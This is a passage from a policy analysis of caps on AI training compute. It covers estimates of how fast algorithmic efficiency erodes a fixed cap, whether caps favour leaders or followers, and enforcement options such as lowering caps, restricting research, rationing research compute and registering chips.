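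A cap on training doesn't restrict the computation a model uses when it answers. Scher and colleagues explicitly exclude prompting, and other methods that do not change a trained model, from their restrictions on research. Caputo argues that the European law's phrase about compute used for training would have to be interpreted very broadly to cover computation at the time of the answer. Aguirre's limit on the speed of each system would restrict this computation, but the limit is set very high.

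The extra cost recurs with every question, so even a rich developer could not afford 40 attempts for every customer. It could afford them for its own research, or for customers with very valuable problems. In a reply to an essay on these costs, Epoch AI points out that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. A follower should therefore be able to offer the same results fairly soon, though by then the leader could be spending the same money on harder problems. The leader could also train its next model on the best of the 40 attempts. Unless the rule counted the computation used for those attempts, the leader would be using uncapped computation to produce better training data.

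### Researchers, human and artificial

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can do this research. A lack of money does not stop leading companies from hiring more of them, since Epoch AI finds that staff account for less than a quarter of spending at the AI companies it could analyse, and compute for 54–62%. A company that no longer had to pay for ever larger training runs could raise salaries considerably.

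Researchers' contribution to a company's success is hard to measure because the best-paid researchers also have the most chips. Epoch AI notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of both researchers and chips. But DeepSeek has produced important methods for saving compute with far fewer chips. Its shortage may even have helped, by making risky ideas for saving compute more worthwhile. An advantage in staff is easier to lose than one in hardware, because researchers can leave.

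AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which could make a small lead grow, because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong this feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in training compute or human staff. Each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising.

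That condition suits a capped world well, because a cap holds training compute fixed. At 9% a point, a developer whose internal model is five points better than its rival's gets 1.09^5 ≈ 1.5 times as much research from the same people and chips. That advantage is substantial, but it would not grow without limit. Above 15% a point, a lead of a few months could widen on its own, and the levelling argument would fail for any developer that could keep its methods and its best model to itself.

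Followers can use AI researchers too, as long as leaders sell access to good models, but they may not be able to run as many. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. Agents run on the same chips as experiments and customer services, so a company with ten times the hardware can run about ten times as many. This advantage seems more likely to become much larger than any other that a per-run cap leaves alone.

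### The laggards' pause and the leaders' moat

Some critics of pauses complain that they help developers who are behind. People said this of some signatories of the 2023 open letter, in particular Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year. A developer with no model near GPT-4's level would have lost nothing by agreeing not to exceed it.

The other complaint is that restrictions protect those who are ahead. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused the American companies of trying to keep their dominance. In its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the analyst Zhang Xiaorong said the companies wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford audits and safety tests,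 while smaller ones would struggle. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to protect itself.

The newspaper's evidence is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had signed enormous contracts for computing power, and that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. These facts are relevant to the companies' motives, but not to who would gain from a given rule. Liu's point about costs is relevant to who would gain, and it is right for small developers, but at a cap of 10^27 FLOP compliance would cost too little to keep out anyone who could pay for the chips. The export controls and measures against distillation that Amodei supports would probably protect the American lead more than audits would, because both reduce what followers can borrow or build.

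Musk's part in both episodes shows that the same person can have opposite interests at different times. Which complaint is right depends on the design of the cap:

| Design | Likely effect | Complaint it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One ceiling near the frontier, with methods spreading freely | Well-funded followers come within a few months of the leader | It serves laggards |
| The same ceiling, with methods kept secret | The developer with most experiment compute pulls ahead again | It entrenches leaders |
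| A ceiling far below the frontier, with old models still in use | Nobody can train a rival to the old models for years | It entrenches leaders |
| A ceiling far below the frontier, with old models banned | Leaders lose their best models | It serves laggards |
| The same yearly amount of research compute for every developer | The leader's surplus chips no longer speed up its research | It serves laggards |
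| The same percentage of each developer's own chips | The ratio of research compute stays as it was | It entrenches leaders |

Both complaints can also be true of a single rule. A cap of 10^27 FLOP on each training run would have stopped OpenAI first. It would have let xAI, whose Grok 4 took about half that much compute, double its largest run, giving it a chance to catch up. A new company without several billion dollars a year could reach neither of them, and would face two entrenched leaders instead of one.

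## How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

A fixed cap on training compute limits capability only for a while, because methods and data keep improving. How fast they improve determines how long the cap restrains developers, and helps determine whether those developers stay level with one another.

### The arithmetic

Let r be the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If r is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. A capability that needs C₀ FLOP today will therefore need

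C₀ × r^(−t)

t years from now. By then, a developer training at a cap of C* will get a model that would take

C* × r^t

with today's methods. That product is the developer's effective compute.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates of r. If r is 3, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need only 10^22 after ln 1000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years. If r is 60, it would take 1.7 years. One server with eight H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks, for about $19,000 at the rental price used earlier.

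| r | Compute needed halves every | Fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP takes | Effective compute after three years at a cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21 months | 17 years | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3 years | 10^29 |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 2.3 years | 8 × 10^29 |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.7 years | 2.2 × 10^31 |

The rate of 1.5 lies below Barnett's range, but experiments on very small models suggest something close to it.

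Barnett argues that governments would have to lower the cap once dangerous models could be trained with the permitted amount of compute. If algorithms kept improving for long enough, a single consumer graphics chip might be enough to train one, and he thinks controlling AI through compute would then probably be infeasible. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Faster progress in methods also means that a cap slows the leader less. Without a cap, the leader's training compute grows about fivefold a year and its methods improve by a factor of r, so its effective compute grows by a factor of about 5r. With a cap, its effective compute grows only by r. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the leader under a cap progresses at ln(r)/ln(5r) of its former speed, which is 41% if r is 3, 59% if r is 10 and 72% if r is 60.

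### How researchers estimate the rate

Measuring r properly would require training models with old methods on today's budgets, and nobody spends $100 million to test methods from 2020. Researchers instead compare existing models, using their release dates, benchmark scores and estimated training compute.

The familiar figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is 2.7-fold a year. The study's statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, now calls this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites a critique by Parker Whitfill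 suggesting that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With newer data, the study's 95% range for r runs from 1.5 to 64.

In their 2025 study, which placed 179 models on one scale, Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods with this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. The value of k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share methods and data and differ mainly in size. It averaged 0.168 across the three families. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so r is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

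A small change in k changes that result a lot. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies an r of 4, while the Llama 3.1 family has a k of 0.12, which implies an r of 20. A lower k implies a higher r because if extra compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Each family contributes only four models, and the full range for r is 1 to 50.

Their equation also implies that if a cap stopped training compute from growing, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. Leading models have gained 0.55 units a year, so the leader would keep a little over half its former speed. But k is uncertain, so the 0.3 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

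Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he found the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them. He then fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Across the scores, the weighted average was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

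The individual lines vary from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok-3, the first model to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that score with far less compute. Scher points out that the world's algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When he reran the analysis without Grok-3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models allow a simpler check. The later one came out seven and a half months after the other and performed better with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

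Critics commenting on Scher's post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they do more computation for each answer. But one of them thought a factor of 3 was too low, and forecast that the compute needed to score 65 would fall nearly thirteenfold between September 2025 and September 2026. Scher forecast a twentyfold fall, with an 80% chance that the true factor would be between 2 and 200.

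Ho's current best guess is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This is higher than his 2024 figure, partly because he now includes post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follow pretraining. He warns that his answer might change from day to day.

Several lower estimates seem to agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a threefold rate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The threefold rate concerns the cost of running models. The price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, of which about threefold remained after the researchers allowed for competition and cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that this estimate depends on two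 benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

| Estimate | What it measures | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute needed for a given score, 2023–2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

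### Catching up is easier than pushing ahead

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. A developer at the cap wants to know how quickly new capabilities will become possible with the same compute. With a single r, the two rates are equal, but there are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster.

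Distillation is the clearest example of an efficiency gain that doesn't advance the frontier. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the BERT model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. An analyst who compared the two would record a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can't produce a better model than the best one at 10^25. Under a cap, the supply of larger models to learn from would stop growing, so distillation would become less useful over time.

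Better data may explain much of the rest. Ho notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so an r of 10 implies it used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2 did. Their differences in design seem much too small to explain that gain. Following an argument by Beren Millidge, he suggests that most of it came from replacing raw web text with filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks developers care about. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. A cap on operations wouldn't prevent a developer from buying better data, so this progress could continue much as before, except where the data came from a larger model.

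The estimates of 16 to 60 are therefore a better guide to how soon others could reproduce today's models than to how fast the best models under a cap would improve. For models at the cap, a range of 3 to 10 seems more plausible, and even 3 may be too high.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The main reason to expect less erosion is that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 that the 2024 study had found.

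They first trained a small transformer and removed modern improvements from it, such as newer ways of representing word order. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer design itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total rose to 76, still far below 22,000, when they added other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word.

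Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, because its loss falls more steeply as compute grows. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text gave another 3.7-fold gain, and it also matters more in larger runs. Improvements that work equally well at any size gave a further 2.6-fold gain.

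Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a log scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that total. At the smallest scale, the total gain is 76-fold, or only 1.5-fold a year.

If a method's advantage grows with the size of the run, progress can appear without any new discovery. Suppose a method saves a factor of

f(C) = κ × C^0.2

where C is training compute and κ is a constant. When training compute grows fivefold, the saving grows by 5^0.2 ≈ 1.4. An analyst would record a 40% gain in efficiency every year, even if researchers had gone home after inventing the method. Under a cap, C stays the same and this gain stops. If the measured r had been 3, the part due to new discoveries would be 3 / 1.4, or about 2.2.

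Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but the same series has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so its yearly gain is zero by that measure. A high measured rate therefore doesn't guarantee any progress over current models. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulation, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

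Still, the rate of 1.5 is too low for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The cap would hold training compute at a high level, where developers already get most of the transformer's benefit. If someone invented another design that worked best in large runs, developers at the cap could benefit from it immediately. A follower that moved from 10^24 FLOP to the cap would also gain more than its extra compute alone suggests, because methods that do little in small runs would start to help. So if efficiency does depend on scale, a shared cap should help followers catch up.

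The evidence for scale dependence also has a serious weakness. The experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and those on LSTMs less than 10^17, so the researchers had to extend their curves across about five powers of ten. They ran no experiments on data and left out everything since 2023, including reasoning models, which by one estimate were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Ho notes that models improved considerably in a recent year when training compute hardly grew. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so small runs have benefited more than the experiments imply.

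### The formal version

Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (T). Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling T, so a developer at the cap could make up for any amount of forbidden compute with better methods. They use an estimate from Epoch AI's data that multiplying effective compute by k adds 6.5 ln(k) points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. Tripling either A or T would therefore add about 7 points.

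The models discussed earlier allow a rough test. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher, with about three times the training compute. The extra compute should account for 7 of those points, which leaves 17 for better methods and gives an r of 2.9. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out 34 months after GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher, with little more than a quarter of the compute, which gives an r of 5.2. This fits the idea that catch-up is faster, since OpenAI was pushing the frontier and Moonshot was following. Both values of r are rough. If the estimate of GPT-5's compute were off by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction, its r could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.0.

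All of this assumes that progress is what Cunningham and colleagues call scale-free, meaning that better methods multiply the value of compute by the same factor in runs of every size. If it isn't, A and T are no longer interchangeable. The 6.5 would then apply only when developers add compute, which a cap forbids. A tripling of efficiency in small experiments might add more or less than 7 points to a model trained at the cap, and nobody has measured efficiency at enough scales to know.

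### How many past discoveries a cap would have blocked

A cap could also slow progress by making new methods harder to find. Barnett tested this by counting how many of the 36 innovations in his catalogue would have fitted within caps of different sizes.

A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have blocked only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s per developer. Nine of the innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers sometimes needed many chips to test them. ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run over many chips, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. Barnett thinks a limit would have even less effect than these counts suggest, since researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

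Barnett's limits are also far stricter than a cap on single training runs. They would apply to everything a researcher computes in a given period, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. His trends suggest that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, will take 10^24 FLOP in total across its experiments. A cap of 10^26 FLOP per run would allow a hundred times that much in one experiment. A cap of 10^24 might start to restrict the larger experiments.

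Counting innovations, however, gives a small adjustment the same weight as the transformer. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab looked at the size of the gains instead, and reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that a limit on compute could hide such advances, because a method that looks modest in a small test might be extremely valuable in a large one. Ho gives reasoning training as a likely example, since it would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

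The transformer supports both sides. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, it contributed more than everything else combined, but Barnett found that its inventors needed very little compute. They could have discovered it under any cap in the published proposals. Much larger runs were needed to show how valuable it was, but a developer could still do those under a cap of 10^26. A cap near today's frontier would therefore block few discoveries. The exceptions would be methods that only work above the cap, and nobody could say how many of those exist.

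### When AI systems do the research

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems doubled the speed of research, efficiency would at first improve by a factor of r² a year instead of r, so a factor of 3 would become 9. At that rate, the fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP would take about three years instead of six.

Past progress also relied on rapid growth in research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort (staff and experiment compute combined) and efficiency both tripled each year. In a simple case that fits their figures, each unit of research effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency. Constant effort would then raise efficiency 4.3-fold over three years, compared with 27-fold if effort tripled every year. A fixed cap would therefore erode much more slowly if companies stopped expanding their research.

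AI makes that unlikely. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The models are also getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research tasks with a budget of 40 GPU-hours. It scores them partly on how efficiently they use compute, with the experts as the baseline. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The quality of the final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

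Ho thinks that his higher estimate of r makes runaway progress more likely than earlier studies suggested, but that scale dependence makes it less likely. He expects compute shortages to prevent it, but still sees roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train in January would take 10^20 by the following January, and a fixed cap would become useless almost immediately.

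A cap is vulnerable partly because a finished model needs little hardware to run. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A developer that had trained a good AI researcher within the cap could run many copies of it without another large training run.

### Entry from below

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer gets a more capable model for the same money. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more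 than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both chips and algorithms improved.

Without a cap, the access effect doesn't make developers equal, because by the time a small company can afford last year's best capability, the performance effect has moved the biggest spender further ahead. A cap on compute stops the biggest spender from paying for a larger training run, but everyone who trains at the cap still benefits from better methods.

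Better algorithms increase the number of developers who can match the capability that the leaders had when the cap began, but not the number who can afford a run at the cap. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 10^27 operations whatever the method, so only cheaper chips, bigger budgets or easier access to computing can let more developers train at that scale.

Suppose governments set a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and a smaller company can afford only 10^25. If r is 3 and the company has access to the same methods as everyone else, it will match the leaders' original models after ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years, or after two years if r is 10. By then, the leaders' effective compute will also have grown a hundredfold, so the company will still have only a hundredth as much. Under the scaling formula used earlier, its loss above the floor will still be about twice theirs.

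In the middle estimate for 2028, nine developers could train at a cap of 10^27 and 24 could train at 10^25. Erosion would therefore let at least 15 more developers reach the leaders' original level within a few years, without bringing any of them to the frontier. If that original level was already dangerous, governments would have more developers to watch.

In one situation that Pilz and colleagues identify, smaller developers do catch up because further improvement stops being useful. A content filter that already catches nearly all harmful phrases gains little from a better model. For such products, the access effect would let smaller developers compete equally with or without a cap. The opposite happens when customers pay to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a court case. A very small advantage can then be worth a great deal, so the leaders would have a strong reason to keep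 looking for one.

### A new lead from unpublished methods

We have assumed so far that the smaller company has the same methods as everyone else, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4.

A cap would make such secrets more valuable. If a leader keeps each new method to itself for six months, its models perform as if they had been trained with √r times as much compute as those of a rival at the same cap. That is a factor of 1.7 if r is 3, 3.2 if r is 10 and 7.7 if r is 60. Faster progress in algorithms therefore increases the reward for secrecy, even if secrets don't last any longer.

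Without a cap, a company with worse methods can make up for them by spending more on compute. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* wrote that people widely believe Meta did this with its largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI with Grok-3. A company already at the cap could not do this and would have to find the missing methods itself, hire someone who knew them, or wait. Companies that had relied on very large training runs might fall behind others with less money and better researchers.

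Mertens and colleagues measured efficiency differences that suggest how large such a lead might be. Methods that spread to everyone improved efficiency 7.5-fold between late 2022 and early 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. The gap between the most and least efficient developers was as large as 61-fold, equivalent to nearly five years of shared progress at that rate. The largest gaps were among weaker models, so a leading company's advantage over its closest rivals is probably much smaller. But Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

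Combining these results with Gan's model of catching up shows how strongly the remaining gap depends on r. In the earlier example, a follower six months behind made a fifth of its progress through its own research and borrowed the rest. Under Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the leader progresses at about 55% of its former speed once its compute stops growing. The gap in capability would then settle at about 43% of its original size. If secrecy halved the rate at which the follower could borrow, the gap would settle at about 86%.

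At the low end of their range, a gain of 0.1 units a year, the leader would keep only 18% of its former speed. That is slightly slower than the follower's own research, so the follower would eventually catch up. At the high end, 0.5 units a year, nearly nine tenths of the gap would remain. The calculation favours the follower, because it assumes that the follower's own research keeps its old speed even after the cap stops larger training runs from contributing to it.

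## What it takes to keep a cap binding

Even under a fixed cap, better training methods make new models more capable, and the leader can pull ahead again if it keeps its methods secret. Governments could respond by lowering the cap, restricting research on training methods, rationing the chips companies use for research, or making companies publish what they find. Each response would also change how many developers end up with similarly capable models.

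### Lowering the cap

To hold capability constant, a cap has to fall each year by r, the same factor as the compute needed for a given capability. A cap that starts at C* must therefore be

C* × r^(−t)

after t years. For models at the cap, the more plausible values of r were 3 to 10. A cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP would then have to fall like this, with chips at $2.74 an hour as before:

| Years | Cap if r is 3 | Rent for one run | Cap if r is 10 | Rent for one run |
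|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $190 million | 10^26 | $190 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $63 million | 10^25 | $19 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $21 million | 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $7 million | 10^23 | $190,000 |

Each cut to the cap allows more developers to afford a training run at the cap. After three years of tenfold annual cuts, such a run would cost less than a researcher's salary, and hundreds of organisations could pay for one. They would also need to keep up with advances in training methods. If a follower's methods improved only twofold a year while the cap fell threefold, each new model it trained at the cap would be weaker than its last.

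Models trained legally under an earlier, higher cap complicate this. If the cap falls exactly as fast as methods improve, a new model is as good as an old one, so owning an old model brings no lasting advantage. But suppose governments cut the cap tenfold a year and methods improve only threefold. After two years, a newcomer's effective compute would be (3/10)², or 9%, of the old model's. Ho's 80% range for r runs from 2 to 50, so a cautious government might well cut too fast, which would protect established companies.

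Governments could order companies to delete the old models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly listed by name the warships each navy had to scrap. Models are harder to scrap because, as Barnett points out, training itself creates many copies on different chips, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that the last copy is gone.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the cap immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could veto a cut in the Council, and would be most tempted to do so when its own developers were preparing a training run as large as the old cap allowed.

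Some people who want to slow AI down would let the cap rise. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that safety work is most productive just before a dangerous capability arrives, so a government should move slowly through that period instead of stopping well short of it. A rising cap would delay convergence. A developer that starts at a tenth of the cap and increases its compute fourfold each year would reach a fixed cap in 20 months, but would need 40 months if the cap doubled every year.

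### Restricting research on training methods

Scher and colleagues would counter the erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Their draft covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general capabilities.

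Steady erosion of the cap is only one of their reasons. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might also need far less compute than current methods.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If the speed of research rises with the square root of effort, as Gan assumes for research compute, then r, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, would drop from 3 to 1.4 with a tenth of the effort and to 1.1 with a hundredth. A thousandfold fall in that compute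 would then take 20 to 63 years instead of about six.

The same slowdown would protect the owners of old models such as GPT-6 Astra. Newcomers could overcome their thousandfold disadvantage in compute only with better methods, which the ban would delay for decades.

The draft would have the opposite effect among the newcomers. Anyone training with more than 10^22 FLOP would first have to show inspectors the code and data. If the list of approved techniques were public, a developer with a secret method would have to either reveal it or do without it.

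Checking such a ban depends more on people than on chips, because many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scher lists 28 measures that governments might use to check compliance or make it more likely. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves. These include resident auditors, like those US nuclear power plants have had since 1978, and AI systems that check a company's code and report only possible violations. Other measures include interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

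As AI systems take over research, interviews with people will reveal less, but Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments normally should not forbid people to investigate ideas, but think that a halt would fail without such a ban. Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Knowledge of how to train AI models is already widespread in private companies, which makes secrecy harder to impose.

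Critics also worry that powers to track researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people would probably end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This reply will persuade only readers who expect someone to build superintelligence soon.

### Rationing research compute

A government could limit the computation available for testing ideas without restricting the ideas themselves. felipecalerof proposes a yearly cap on each company's research compute, counting both failed and successful experiments, and a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. A separate cap on each training run would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. Companies could earn a larger allowance by showing they can manage faster progress safely.

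In the earlier example of developers X and Y, an allowance of 10^27 FLOP a year would cut X's experiments to a tenth and slow its research to Y's speed. X's methods would then improve 1.4-fold a year instead of threefold, so the rule would both slow the erosion of the cap and remove X's main advantage.

felipecalerof acknowledges in a footnote that company-level limits would bind only the leaders and let more followers converge, and regards this as worse for some kinds of risk. It may also defeat part of the purpose. Ten companies that each used the full allowance would do as much computation as X did before, and what they published would help all of them. A government might therefore need a limit on the whole field as well.

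Barnett's catalogue suggests that only very tight limits on research compute would slow the discovery of new methods much. But he counted experiments designed by people. AI systems that do research need chips too, so limiting research compute also limits how many of these systems a company can run. Such limits should therefore slow discovery more now than the historical record implies, provided auditors count the compute these systems use.

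The AI Futures Project would limit how companies divide their compute instead of setting a fixed allowance. American companies would have to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Like other limits set as shares, this would leave X its tenfold advantage in chips, but X would lose its advantage in customer data because companies would agree not to train on it. The group also suggests allowing only models at least nine months old to assist with AI research. By then a follower could probably buy access to the same model, so the leader would no longer have better models assisting its research, though it could still run more copies of them.

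All these rules require deciding what counts as research, which is difficult because a company may use the same model to write training data and to prepare its accounts. felipecalerof would count any computation whose results help research, and would check the total by subtracting customer use from the total capacity of the company's chips. The AI Futures Project wants auditors inside the companies with the same access as privileged employees. It would make safety research public because auditors cannot reliably tell it apart from work on capabilities, and a company has little reason to use its own compute on advances that it must share with competitors.

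### Registering chips and checking their use

Inspectors cannot enforce any of these limits without knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored site. States would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register, which they would update every 90 days. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

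The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. The draft estimates that a cluster of this size could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the cap of 10^24. As training methods improved, the threshold would have to fall along with the cap. If it fell by a factor of r each year, it would reach a single H100 after ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years for r = 3, and after 1.2 years for r = 10. A register therefore cannot replace restrictions on research, because without them it would soon have to cover individual chips.

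New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask what evidence would satisfy a distrustful rival government. Their answers, together with those in MIRI's later work, come to this:

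| What inspectors need to establish | What they would use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, counts and cameras, or chips that report their own location | Visits could start at once; secure reporting may take two to five years to develop |
| That no oversized training run is under way | Records of the chips' work, with samples repeated in a data centre both sides trust | No such data centre exists yet |
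| That chips are only serving existing models | Network connections too slow for training but fast enough for answering questions | Small changes to existing equipment |
| That a permitted run uses approved methods | The code and data, shown at the training site | Needs access more than new technology |

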